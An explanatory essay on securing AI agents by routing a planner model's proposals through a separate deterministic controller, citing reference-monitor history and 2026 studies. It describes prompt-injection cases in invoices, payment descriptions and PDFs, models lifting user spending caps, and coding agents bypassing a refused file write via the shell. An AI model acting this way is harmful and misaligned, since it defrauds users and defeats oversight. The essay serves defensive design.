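# Separating what an AI proposes from what gets executed

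## Why an AI's proposed actions are checked by a separate controller

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses actions, such as sending an email, changing a firewall rule or paying a bill, and ordinary software carries them out. In the simplest agents, the software does whatever the model chooses. In another design, the component that chooses, called the planner, can only write proposals. Each proposal is a structured request for one action and has no effect until a separate component, the controller, admits it. The controller allows, refuses or replaces the action according to a set of rules called the policy. The idea comes from computer security of the early 1970s and applies well beyond office software. Google, for instance, has let an AI propose data-centre cooling settings that a local control system then checks.

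### One payment, two designs

Suppose an invoice for €4,200 reaches a company's accounts inbox. The planner, here a language model, reads it and fills in a proposal to pay the supplier €4,200 on Friday, to a specified account number. The controller looks the supplier up in the company's own register, compares the account number there with the one in the proposal, checks that nobody has already paid the invoice, and applies the company's limits. If payments above €1,000 need a person's approval, the controller requests it. When every check passes, the controller issues an execution grant, a record that permits this one payment, and the payment service sends the money using bank credentials that the planner never holds.

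In a banking example from *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for planning agent deployments, the customer approves a payment in the bank's own interface. The approval covers the account, payee, amount, currency and execution date, and a change to any of them requires a new approval. The service that executes the payment checks the approval and the current policy again before committing it. If a required check or the record of past actions becomes unavailable, new payments stop, which engineers call failing closed.

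*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a payment made without a separate controller. A bank's payment agent and a corporate customer's treasury agent settle it using only API keys and access tokens, which are in effect passwords for software. Both companies limit what their agents may do, but the limits are in contracts and separate systems that neither agent can read while it runs, so nothing checks the payment against them before the money is sent. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents in commerce, also warns that an attacker's text can lead a model to reveal or misuse the credentials it holds.

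Putting the check in a different program does not help much if the same party can change both programs. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) compares two versions of an account transfer. In one, a single party controls the agent, the policy service, the credentials, the ledger interface and the means of updating them all, so the agent in effect authorizes itself. In the other, a different party controls the final boundary and the rule for what it accepts. The agent's side can still propose a transfer, gather credentials and start an attempt, but it cannot post the transfer alone.

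### Taking over a planner with text

*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a run of fraudulent invoices for around $88,000 that the firm Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. To a human reader, the emails looked like ordinary fraud, with a message posing as the company's chief executive, an invented reply chain, and a 10% discount about to expire. They also contained text addressed to any AI agent that might be reading the inbox, hidden from human readers in white one-pixel type and invisible Unicode characters.

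Prompt injection hides instructions in content that a model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. It resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that the defence against SQL injection relies on the database engine keeping commands and data apart. This does not work for a language model, which predicts the next token, a fragment of a word, from all the text so far, without separating the owner's text from a fraudster's. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and advises designers to rely on deterministic safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

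The damage an injection can do then depends on the planner's permissions. Least privilege is the principle that a component holds only the permissions its present task needs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it in a 1975 list of design principles. The notes *Protection of Information* summarize the list, which also includes verifying every access and refusing access by default. A planner that handles invoices needs to read them and submit proposals, but it doesn't need the bank password. A model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person, according to a rule of thumb that David C repeats from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger who emails the accounts department can ask for money but can't send it, so the model that reads the email should have the same limits.

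Filters and training that make prompt injection rarer are still worth having, but the controller has to work when they fail. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying company agents, requires access checks and approval gates to hold even if the model obeys instructions planted in what it reads.

### Three properties from 1972

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out what such a check needs. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to plan for a user who would write programs to seize control of it. The study proposed a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program with a list of what that program's user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely.

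Unless the controller is tamper-proof, the program it controls can rewrite the rules, including its own spending caps, and the controller's verdicts can no longer restrain it. For example, PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that nine of the ten frontier models that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested bypassed policies their users had set and lifted the spending caps.

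Anderson reasoned that any program that can skip the check is part of the security mechanism too and has to meet the same standard. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that access checks sat inside individual tools. When the file tool refused a write, the same write succeeded through the command line, which skipped the check.

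The mechanism's size also matters. A very large one may work, but nobody can show that it works in every case, so nobody has grounds to certify it.

Anderson's example of failure was the Honeywell HIS 635 computer and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each program to its own area of memory. For input and output, though, a program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Even if GCOS III itself counted as the reference monitor, it was too large, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. Anderson cited the number of successful break-ins as evidence that it was not tamperproof either.

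### Why a rule in the prompt does not qualify

Many agents' only safeguard is a sentence in the prompt, such as "never pay a supplier who is not on the register". Li and colleagues find that such rules fail every part of Anderson's standard. Nothing forces the model to apply the rule, so the model can skip it. The model reads the rule in the same input as an invoice, so text in the invoice can override the rule. The rule also cannot be verified, because its effect depends on a neural network that nobody can inspect case by case.

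Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) tested a rule of this sort in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. An agent running on GPT-4.1-mini had to summarize a document and email the summary. The document contained instructions to send secret files to an outside address, and the prompt forbade leaks. In all five trials, the agent believed the document's false claim of a mandatory compliance audit and sent top-secret merger plans. With a monitor outside the model, the agent leaked nothing in any trial and still completed a harmless version of the task every time. The results show that an external check can stop an agent from leaking when a written prohibition fails to, though five trials with a small model are little evidence of how often a newer one would be fooled.

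In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) accept that training makes attacks succeed less often, but argue that it can't guarantee they will fail. If trusted instructions and outside text arrive in one stream, and the model tells them apart only by their content, they argue that some outside text will pass for an instruction. Their proof is a sketch, and it shows that such text exists, not that anyone can find it easily. A low failure rate may be good enough for some uses, but it offers little reassurance in payments, where a fraudster can send any number of invoices and needs only one to work.

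Using a second model as the checker moves the check out of the planner's prompt, but that model may still be open to attack. Li and colleagues found that a model-based permission monitor still received text the agent controlled, so the same kind of attack can reach it.

### Deciding, enforcing, and the parts that have to work

"The controller" covers two jobs, making a decision and enforcing it, that often run on different machines. The *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards agency, calls the component that makes the decision the policy decision point and the one that enforces it the policy enforcement point. A policy information point supplies the facts. In the payment example, the controller's rules determine the decision, the payment service enforces it, and the supplier register provides the facts.

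A controller's decisions only protect a system if they are enforced. *Faramesh* (2026), a control layer for agents, lists three trusted parts, which are the code that puts proposals into a standard form, the decision engine and the log. It also assumes that the endpoints which execute actions will follow the engine's decisions. This assumption matters as much as the engine, because an endpoint that accepts requests from elsewhere can execute actions the engine has refused.

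*Autonomy in Check* (Ahmad, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guards a small wireless network. Its controller signs a receipt for each action it approves. A separate program, the only one with write access to the tables that steer network traffic, verifies the signature before changing them. This program can only choose among settings installed beforehand, so an attacker who took it over could not create new rules.

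The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for the security guarantee to hold. Its purpose is to make designers write down what they are relying on, and the list tends to be longer than the word "controller" suggests. For *Tether* (2026), a monitor for agents that type terminal commands, it includes:

- the operating-system kernel and the layer that traces calls to it
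- the driver for a temporary copy of the file system
- the network proxy
- the code that infers what a command will do
- the compiler, runtime and proof checker of Lean 4, the language of its policy engine

Lean allows mechanical proofs about the policy engine, which is the sort of scrutiny Anderson wanted. But the engine runs on top of a kernel, and a modern kernel has millions of lines of code, far more than GCOS III, which Anderson judged too big to certify. *Tether* leaves attacks on the kernel out of scope. Putting a small, proven policy engine on a large, unproven kernel is a common compromise in this field, so it helps to check which code has been proven when reading any security claim.

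### Five kinds of compromise

A component is compromised when it no longer serves its owner, whether because of manipulated input, error, misaligned aims or takeover. The guarantees a controller can provide depend on which component is compromised.

| Compromise | What has gone wrong | In the payment example |
|---|---|---|
| Misled planner | The planner works as built, on false or hostile inputs | Hidden text in an invoice leads it to propose the fraudster's account |
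| Arbitrary planner | The planner may output anything at all | It submits variant after variant, looking for one that passes |
| False information | The controller works, but the facts it receives are wrong | The supplier register lists the fraudster's account number |
| Corrupted policy source | The rules no longer express what the owner wants | Someone has raised the approval threshold to €1 million |
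| Compromised controller | The deciding or enforcing code, or its keys, serve someone else | The payment service accepts forged grants |

A designer who assumes that the planner could propose anything doesn't need to know why it misbehaves. A check that works under this assumption also works when the planner has been misled, because the assumption already covers any proposal a misled planner could send. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) takes the assumption to its extreme by treating the model itself as a superhuman adversary that may be misaligned from the start. In *AID-Guard*, Tong, Dai and Guo (2026) tested a controller with a planner fully controlled by the attacker. The controller blocked all 44 attacks and admitted all 44 matching legitimate proposals. Under the strictest setting, however, the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed fell by 35 to 44 percentage points.

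False information is harder to deal with, because a controller can apply its rules correctly and still make the wrong decision. In Ahmad and colleagues' system, the planner and the controller work from the same record of network conditions. The controller permits drastic steps only when the measured threat is severe, so an attacker who hides the evidence of an attack can get it to refuse the isolation that would stop the attack. The system also tracks how uncertain the measurements are, and when the researchers silenced two of three sensors, the uncertainty score rose to 0.6. But the controller responds to uncertainty with more restraint, which guards against overreaction and does not help stop an undetected attack.

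The facts a controller relies on can also be uncertain when no attacker is involved. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a message that draws on two earlier ones. A classifier estimates the chance of confidential content at 0.45 for one and 0.25 for the other. A controller that treats anything below 0.5 as harmless would let the new message through. But if the two are independent, the chance that at least one contains confidential content is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 0.59. If nothing is assumed about how they are related, the chance could be as high as 0.70.

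The policy source can fail without anyone noticing. *CONTINUITY* (2026), which describes a scheme for passing security information between agent components, considers an attack that presents an out-of-date policy so that a withdrawn permission still looks valid. Palumbo and colleagues allow a language model to translate a company's written rules into formal ones, but warn that the translation may drop a clause, in which case the monitor would correctly enforce an incomplete policy.

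The damage from a compromised controller depends on which part is compromised. In Tong and colleagues' design, an attacker who steals the key that confirms a user's presence can fake that confirmation but cannot forge the user's original approval. An attacker who takes over the gateway or the store of current permissions defeats the core protection.

### What the controller guarantees

Bhattarai and Vu state the basic claim as a theorem. The controller is a function that takes an action, its parameters and its context, and returns "allow" or "deny". If the controller is correctly implemented, deterministic and free of language models, and if every action has to pass through it, then no sequence of planner outputs can cause an action that the controller denies or one outside the permitted list.

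An action can run only if the controller passes it, and the controller passes only what the policy allows, so the planner can't get a forbidden action executed, however persuasive, clever or hostile it is. The planner chooses the action and its parameters, but it must not supply the context used to judge them. If it could report that "the manager has approved this", it could influence the controller's decision. Tong and colleagues therefore have trusted services reconstruct identity, the origin of data and current permissions from their own records.

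Most of the difficulty lies in the two conditions, which Palumbo and colleagues call complete mediation and faithful observation. Complete mediation means that the monitor intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect, and faithful observation means that the facts it receives are true. *Trident* (2026), another monitor for agents, also requires a fixed top-level policy and a trustworthy channel for human approval. The guarantee holds even if the planner is misled or behaves arbitrarily. It does not hold if the monitor receives false information, which violates faithful observation, or if the controller is compromised and therefore no longer correct. If the policy is corrupted, the theorem still holds, but it applies to rules the owner never wanted.

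This guarantee covers only authorization. The planner may still propose fraudulent payments or lie about why a payment failed. It may also do harm with permitted actions, singly or in combination. Bhattarai and Vu note that a user with permission to send email can send harmful email. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, report an attack on a bank's assistant that worked only through what the assistant said. They sent a customer €0.02 with instructions in the payment description. When the customer asked to see recent transactions, the assistant read the description and delivered a convincing phishing message. A controller in front of the payment service would have had nothing to refuse until the customer acted on that message.

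## Limiting the planner to a fixed set of proposals

A controller can apply its policy only if it can work out what a proposal would do. This is easy with the invoice, because the controller can compare each field of the proposal with its records. Many agents instead propose actions as free text, most often as commands for a shell, the program that runs typed instructions on a computer. Many different commands can have the same effect, and the controller has to recognize all of them.

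### Why command text is hard to check

In an example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, a developer wants the agent to use curl, a program that fetches web addresses, only on GitHub, and writes a rule that allows commands beginning with "curl http://github.com/". The rule fails to match if an option comes before the address, the address begins with "https", or the command keeps the address in a variable. Because this rule permits commands, the developer only has to answer an extra question when it fails to match. When a rule forbids commands, a failed match can let through an action it was meant to stop. For instance, a rule against commands that begin with "git push" doesn't match the same push written as "git -C . push". Anthropic calls such patterns fragile and warns that a rule about command text is not a security boundary around a program.

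Checking a command more carefully helps only up to a point, because the checker can still interpret it differently from the computer that runs it. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) found that all eight coding agents tested approved some commands as harmless even though they wrote files or started other programs when run.

The alternative is to let the planner choose only from predefined actions. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, compare the two approaches for an assistant that sorts a user's files. With a full shell, the assistant could in principle do any sorting job, but reading a malicious file could lead it to run any command. Asking the user to confirm each command helps little if the user can't understand the commands. In the strictest alternative, which they call the action-selector pattern, the model turns the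 user's request into one of several hard-coded commands and never sees the results, so text hidden in a file can't reach it.

Most planners need to see results, so hostile text can still reach them. A fixed list won't prevent that text from misleading the planner, but it limits what the planner can then propose.

### A finite action calculus

Bhattarai and Vu give the idea a formal definition. A finite action calculus has four parts, written F = (A, T, P, σ):

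- A is a finite set of action types, such as "send email".
- T is a system of types for the parameters, which settles, for example, that a document number must be a number.
- P is a set of policy predicates, which are conditions that are true or false of a given proposal.
- σ is the controller's decision function from their theorem, which returns "allow" or "deny".

The planner writes a proposal using only the action types in A. If σ returns "allow", trusted code called an adapter translates the proposal into a call to an email server or database. The planner never writes that call, so it can't add an extra option or a second command.

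In one example, a research assistant has six actions: retrieve, read a document, summarize it, write to memory, send an email, and declassify, which explicitly releases protected content. A PDF contains hidden text that tells the assistant to email a private cryptographic key to an attacker. The planner cannot propose a shell command because the list has no action for running one, but it can still propose an email with the key in its body. The controller refuses to send that email because the content comes from a confidential source and nobody has declassified it.

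The example also shows that how much a fixed list restricts the planner depends on the actions' parameters. An email body can hold any text, so a type check can't distinguish a leaked key from a harmless summary. The controller can distinguish them only because labels record where the data came from. It would have much less to check if the action were "send the weekly summary to the project list", with no free text and no choice of recipient. A short list of actions with unrestricted parameters may therefore restrict a planner less than a long list of actions with narrow ones.

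### Six proposals for guarding a network

Ahmad and colleagues built a small wireless network whose automated planner can make only six kinds of proposal, each with an impact number assigned by the designers. They built it with places like hospital wards in mind, where clinical alarms and routine readings share a network. The planner monitors the traffic and responds to suspected attacks. If someone manipulates its measurements, it could throttle the alarms or leave an infected device connected.

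| Proposal | Impact | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 0 | Watches traffic without changing it |
| Request approval | 0 | Suspends direct action and asks an operator |
| Roll back | 1 | Returns to the last stable approved state |
| Limit rate | 2 | Slows some traffic, but exempts protected flows |
| Escalate | 3 | Sends traffic for inspection on more powerful equipment |
| Isolate | 4 | Cuts off devices or flows that are not critical |

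A planner that could set these numbers could mark an isolation as harmless. *KAIJU* (2026), a control layer for language-model agents, likewise has each tool's developer declare the tool's impact when writing it, and the model cannot change that declaration.

The controller, which Ahmad and colleagues call a governor, admits a proposal only if it meets all five of these conditions:

1. The proposal is on the list, and its parameters have valid types and values.
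2. A restrictive action does not touch protected traffic, unless the policy contains an explicit exemption.
3. The action leaves enough spare bandwidth for protected services, set at 6.4 kilobits per second in the prototype.
4. At least 500 milliseconds have passed since the last approved action on the same part of the network.
5. The action's impact does not exceed a bound that depends on how severe the threat looks and how uncertain the measurements are.

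The bound in the fifth condition is max(1, 4s·c(u)), where s is severity and u is uncertainty. The factor c(u) is 1 when u is at most 0.5, then falls linearly to 0 at u = 1.

Suppose the severity is 0.9 and the uncertainty is 0.6. The uncertainty is one fifth of the way from 0.5 to 1, so c(u) is 0.8 and the bound is 4 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 2.88. Limiting the rate has an impact of 2, which is within the bound. Escalation has an impact of 3, so the controller rejects it. If the uncertainty were 0.5 or less, the bound would be 3.6 and the controller would allow escalation, but it would still reject isolation, which has an impact of 4.

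If severity runs from 0 to 1, as the factor of 4 implies, isolation passes only when severity is exactly 1 and uncertainty is at most 0.5. Even at a severity of 0.99, the bound is 3.96 and the controller blocks isolation. The planner will therefore nearly always have to ask an operator before isolating a device, which it can do at any level of uncertainty because a request for approval has an impact of 0. The minimum bound of 1 likewise keeps rollback available. An attacker can exploit this caution by making the measurements look unreliable. At the uncertainty of 0.6 that the silenced sensors produced, the controller blocks isolation however severe the threat looks.

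When the controller rejects a proposal, it reports which condition failed and sometimes suggests a milder action. A hostile planner could use this feedback to learn which proposals pass. The policy already permits those proposals, so the feedback is dangerous mainly when the policy is too loose.

### From approval to enforcement

An approved proposal still has to change how the network treats traffic. The traffic rules sit inside the Linux kernel as eBPF programs, small programs that the kernel checks before loading. They read their settings from tables that only one component, which Ahmad and colleagues call the compiler, can change.

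The compiler first verifies the controller's receipt, which contains the time, the approved action, a hash (a short fingerprint) of the network state the controller evaluated, and an HMAC (a keyed checksum) computed over all three. If someone changes the action after approval, the checksum no longer matches. The compiler also adds each receipt to a log that accepts only new entries.

Ahmad and colleagues state that only the controller holds the checksum key. But verifying an HMAC takes the same key that produced it, so the compiler must either have the key too or ask the controller to verify each receipt. If the compiler has the key, an attacker who takes over the compiler can forge receipts and put false approvals in the log. A public-key signature would avoid this problem, since the compiler could verify receipts without being able to create them.

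### What the testbed showed

The researchers ran the system on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer that served as the gateway between three microcontrollers and a university 5G test network. The microcontrollers sent short alarm messages ten times a second and longer routine readings once a second. One planner followed fixed rules, and another used Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024.

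In a run without attacks, the language model made 473 decisions. The software treated 422 of them as "do nothing" because they were prose or badly formed output. The other 51 were structured proposals, of which the controller admitted 13 and refused 38. It refused 19 because they were invalid, such as a rate limit of zero, 5 because they would have restricted protected traffic, and 14 because they were too drastic for the measured threat. A newer model would probably make fewer formatting mistakes, so the 75% refusal rate is weak evidence of how a current planner would perform. The last two groups of refusals are more informative, because those proposals were well formed but wrong for the situation, and a format check alone would have admitted them.

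The second test concerned oscillation. An attacker who keeps changing behaviour can make a planner switch settings back and forth, and after each switch the settings briefly fail to match the traffic. To imitate this, a test program sent 300 proposals straight to the controller at twice the rate that the 500-millisecond waiting period allows. The controller refused 149 of them for arriving too soon, as expected, because at that rate every other proposal comes too early. The waiting period slows oscillation but does not stop it, so an attacker could still cause up to two changes a second on each part of the network.

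Under Ahmad and colleagues' definition, the waiting period also restarts after any approved action, even a harmless one. A program that can reach the controller could therefore keep restarting it with monitoring requests, leaving the real planner fewer chances to act. Separate waiting periods for mild and strong actions would make this harder.

The checks take very little time. Average decision times ranged from 28 to 55 microseconds across the scenarios, and 99% of decisions took less than about 130 microseconds, even under attack. Approved settings took longer to take effect, 2.616 milliseconds on average, and in that time an attacker's burst got about 1,279 bytes through. Stricter admission rules can't remove this delay, because it begins only after the controller approves the change.

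The results leave open whether the controller protected the alarms. The researchers measured how regularly alarm messages arrived in four half-hour baseline runs without attacks. With the rule-based planner, 99% of messages came no more than 7.27 milliseconds late with the controller on and 7.02 milliseconds late with it off, and none went missing. These figures show that the controller doesn't disturb normal traffic, but they can't show that it prevents harm, because the alarms were just as regular without it. Better evidence of protection is that the controller refused proposals that would have restricted alarm traffic, including ten in each of two attack runs.

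The network also had only three devices and one enforcement node. Traffic never came close to filling the spare bandwidth, so the third condition was never tested. Neither planner requested approval or rolled back a change during the attacks. With several gateways, the controllers would also have to share their records of recent actions. Otherwise, a planner could avoid the waiting period by sending its next proposal to a different gateway.

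### How often a planner may change course

Rapid changes can cause problems even without an attacker. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, ran two agents on a mobile network that divides its radio capacity into slices for different users. The first agent enlarged a slice's share whenever that slice's messages were slow. The second saved energy by shrinking the total capacity whenever some of it looked idle. It therefore removed the spare capacity that the first agent had created, and the messages slowed down again. Each agent's actions made sense for its own goal, but neither agent had information about the other.

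Delay makes such a conflict worse. If a change takes seven seconds to appear in the measurements and an agent acts every five, the agent will correct a problem that its previous action has already fixed. The researchers put a controller called AURA in front of the network. It admits a change only if the shares fit within the total capacity and the protected slice keeps its minimum, if nothing has altered the same setting in the past eight seconds, and if the change is large enough to matter. Eight seconds is longer than the estimated delay, so every admitted change is based on measurements that reflect the previous change to that setting.

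They argue from this that the system must settle. The number of possible settings is finite, and each allowed change improves the most important unmet goal without harming a more important one that is already met, so the changes must eventually end. The final setting is workable, though not necessarily the best one.

The argument depends on the agents trying to improve something, which AURA doesn't check. A hostile agent could raise the total capacity by two units, wait eight seconds, lower it by two, and repeat this forever, and every step would pass AURA's checks. The waiting period would limit the speed of these changes, and the feasibility rule would limit their range, but nothing would stop them.

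With the two sensible agents, AURA reduced the swings in total capacity from 8.4 to 0.4 resource blocks, the network's unit of radio capacity. The second slice missed its throughput target 40% of the time when the agents acted freely and 0.3% of the time with AURA. Most of the improvement probably came from the feasibility rule, which accounted for 537 of the 548 refusals. The waiting period accounted for the other 11. The agents followed simple rules and the radio link was simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how language-model planners would behave.

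Waiting periods are one of several ways to stabilize a control loop. *Closed-Loop L4S-as-a-Service in 5G-Advanced* (2026), a design for keeping delays low on 5G networks, starts from a simple model of overcorrection. In this model, e is the gap between the actual delay and its target, K is how strongly the system reacts, and G is how much a given adjustment changes the gap. After one correction the gap is (1 − KG)e, so it shrinks only if K is between 0 and 2/G. For example, the gap halves with each correction if KG is 0.5, but changes sign and grows by half each time if KG is 2.5.

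G changes with the traffic, so a single fixed K isn't reliable, and the design adds further limits. It ignores deviations within a margin of 5 milliseconds, waits for three bad measurement windows in a row before taking stronger action, and makes at most one adjustment of limited size per window. If the system still starts to oscillate, the design lengthens the windows. An automatic scaling system for language-model servers in *Taming the Chaos* (2025) also enforces a minimum interval between changes and uses different thresholds for adding and removing servers, so that a small fluctuation doesn't trigger both.

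All these limits delay good responses as well as bad ones. With two-second windows, a rule that waits for three bad windows lets an attack run for about six seconds before the strongest measures begin. The right setting depends on whether a late response or a needless one would do more damage, and the planner should not be able to influence it.

### What a fixed list cannot express

AURA also shows how a list of proposals can leave out a needed action. The slice that the first agent was supposed to protect missed its latency target in 92.9% of measurements with AURA and 84.5% without it. AURA did not cause all of these misses, since delays on the test platform were high in every run, including those with no agents. But the format of the proposals ruled out an obvious remedy, which was to raise the slice's share and the total capacity together. Once the shares added up to the total, no slice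 could grow unless the total grew too, and each proposal could change only one setting. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang suggest adding a proposal that raises both.

Designers can't foresee every such case. In a customer-service example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, the system blocks any reasonable request that nobody thought to put on the list. If the file assistant uses hard-coded commands, the people who write them do most of the work, and the assistant loses much of the flexible searching that made a language model attractive.

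Bhattarai and Vu answer the objection that a fixed list is too restrictive by arguing that a deployer can add any legitimate action to it, as long as free-form execution stays out. This is a good answer for paying invoices or managing a network, where the same few actions recur. It is less convincing for programming or research, where much of an agent's value comes from handling tasks that nobody planned for. Each added action also needs an adapter that works correctly and a policy that covers its parameters.

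One compromise is to let the planner write commands in a restricted language and turn them into typed actions before checking them. Li's ShellPlan accepts a strict subset of shell syntax, compiles each command into a plan, checks the plan and then carries out that same plan without passing any text to a shell. In tests with ten models, attacks succeeded in 62 of 90 runs without protection and in none with ShellPlan. The number of legitimate tasks completed fell from 93 to 74 out of 100, a drop of about 20%, which is twice the limit that Bhattarai and Vu propose for such systems. Most of the losses were among smaller models, and the six frontier models completed all 36 of their standard programming tasks. A capable planner can often rephrase a refused command in a form that the system accepts, so a restricted language may prevent fewer legitimate tasks as models improve.

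A typed format doesn't make the policy behind it correct. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a controller that read command strings and another that accepted only typed proposals. Of 117 workable attempts to get around the rules, 43.6% got past the first controller. Only 18 of the attempts could be written as typed proposals, and four of those (22.2%) got past the second, which shows that a dangerous action can arrive in a valid format. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the second covers only those 18 attempts.

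### When a listed action can run anything

A list of permitted actions loses most of its value once one of those actions can run arbitrary code. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of devbox, a tool that runs other commands inside a development environment. A rule that permits "devbox run" followed by anything also permits a command that deletes the project. Narrower rules on other tools don't help, just as the file tool's refusal didn't prevent the same write through the command line. An agent with a shell can use curl to reach unapproved websites even if its web-fetching tool blocks them.

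The problem can be hard to spot because the action may look narrow. "Run the project's tests" needs no parameters, yet it executes whatever code the test files contain. If the list also lets the planner edit those files, the planner can use the two actions together to run any program. ShellPlan has this limitation too. It can allow npm, a tool that runs JavaScript projects' own scripts, but its proof about which files and programs a command can touch doesn't cover what those scripts do.

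A designer who reviews a list of allowed actions has to consider what the planner could achieve by combining them, including any that write something another action will later execute. In a payment system, the designer may be able to remove every such combination. A coding agent has to run code to do its job, so its controller also needs operating-system limits, which apply to whatever the code tries to do.

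## Placing the check so that no action can avoid it

Suppose a coding agent writes a script that uploads a file, then asks to run the script. A check on the agent's tool calls receives only the request to run the script, because the upload isn't a separate tool call. A check in the operating system can stop the upload itself, but it has no record of what the user asked for. Where a check is placed therefore determines which actions it can stop and how much information it has about them.

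*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's choice can take effect, including calls to remote tool servers, programs that the agent starts, direct network connections, and jobs that a scheduler runs later. None of the positions it examines for the check covers all 15.

### Five positions compared

| Position | Information available | What can avoid the check | Trusted parts |
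|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent program | Values passed to each wrapped function | Any action outside those functions | The agent's own process |
| At the tool call | Tool name, parameters and the session so far | What an approved script or background program does afterwards | The harness, which is the software around the model that runs its tools |
| At a network gateway | Full content of the requests that pass through it | Local files and programs, and connections by another route | The gateway, and the network rules that force traffic through it |
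| At the operating-system boundary | Files, programs and network addresses, but not the user's request | Operations for which nobody installed a check | The kernel, or the host of a virtual machine |
| At the resource | Each request to that resource, and the resource's current state | Actions on other resources | The resource's own code and keys |

A check inside the agent program is easy to install, but Kodathala (2026) points out in *aiAuthZ* that if the process is compromised, so is any permission system inside it. Moving the check outside doesn't help if the agent keeps other tools that can perform the same actions without going through it. When Kodathala left two agents' built-in tools switched on alongside an external gateway, the model used a built-in tool to perform the sensitive action, bypassing the gateway.

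A gateway can inspect a full proposal, including its parameters, which often contain the danger. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage servers, gives the example of a command that sets how many copies of a service should run. Setting the number to zero shuts the service down. Network rules can force all of a program's traffic through the gateway, but *Stop Means Stop* (2026) notes that they miss effects that do not use the network, such as a write to a shared folder that another program acts on.

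The operating system can catch those effects. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts rules in the kernel that apply to an agent and every program it starts, so a ban on committing code also covers a commit inside a script. This slowed agent tasks by 1.9% and kernel compilation, a demanding job, by up to 8.4%. But the kernel handles only low-level events, so a rule against one named program misses a different program that does the same job. The kernel can still check that program's file writes and connections.

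A check can cover far fewer actions in practice than its position allows. By Toyoda and colleagues' analysis, a check at the tool call can cover five of the 15 paths, a simple gateway can cover one, and a kernel check can cover 13. They then ran 15 actions along four of the paths. ActPlane checked seven and missed eight, including all seven calls to tool servers, because it had no check installed for them. A tool-call check combined with a gateway checked only those seven calls. Together, the two arrangements would have checked 14 of the 15 actions.

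Claims of complete coverage therefore need testing. *Governed MCP* (2026), another kernel-level design, withdrew an earlier claim to cover 100% of 123 paths and disclosed six that had no check.

A check at the resource covers every route to that resource. A payment service receives the same transfer request whether it comes from a tool call or a script, but it has no information about what else the agent has done. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controllers that check agents' actions, gives the example of an agent that reads customer records and then emails an outside address. Each action is permitted on its own, so separate checks at the database and the mail server would allow both. The specification therefore has the controller record the user's request, the agent's earlier actions and the sensitivity of the data it has read. *A Five-Plane Reference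 Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that a controller needs to observe even the actions it is not meant to block, because later decisions depend on that history.

The same policy can also have different effects in different positions. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) tests Shaw's own system, Oathpost, which applies one policy inside the agent program, at a coding agent's tool calls, at a tool gateway and at a web proxy. In 1,865 comparisons per run, two positions always agreed when both could express the case and reach a decision. But some positions lacked the information a rule needed. If a policy allows only listed destinations and the gateway supplies no destination, Oathpost marks the rule "not applicable" and allows the call. An operator therefore has to test that each rule can take effect at the chosen position. Speed also differed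 between positions. On one laptop, the median decision took 39.5 milliseconds inside the agent program and 91.8 at the tool gateway.

### What coding agents enforce today

Li and colleagues compared coding agents with operating systems, which had to solve the same problem decades ago. They took 116 mechanisms, such as file permissions, memory limits and audit logs, from standard textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in today's agents.

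Of the 116 operating system mechanisms, only 11 were fully present in agents, and 65 were missing. Another 26 existed, but their protection depended on the model following instructions or on a check that an action could bypass by taking another path. The remaining 14 worked differently enough that the usual reasoning about them no longer applies. Most of the missing mechanisms were protections, such as privilege levels, resource limits and tamper-proof records, so agents have an operating system's functions without most of its safeguards.

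The researchers judged 84 of the mechanisms only by analyzing documentation and design. They tested 25 others in thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The results matched their analysis for 16, made it more precise for 7, and changed the rating of 2 from missing to partly present. The experiments tested whether a boundary holds, not how often real attacks succeed, and the products change quickly.

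The experiments also showed that a model can easily get around the products' checks, which apply to single tools rather than the whole process. In all five runs with Gemini CLI in its most permissive mode, a real model completed a write that the file tool forbids, in four of them after the file tool had refused it. The experiment involved no attacker, so a model can get around such a check just by continuing to try. Starting a sub-agent didn't narrow permissions. In all 45 runs, the sub-agent could write outside the project folder exactly when its parent could.

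### Holding an action until its purpose is clear

A monitor that covers every path still has to decide what to allow, sometimes before there is enough evidence. For example, an agent might follow an online guide to set up a project, where one step is to install a script that runs whenever someone commits code. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, so it isn't clear that the guide is an attack until the script runs and tries to send out a private key.

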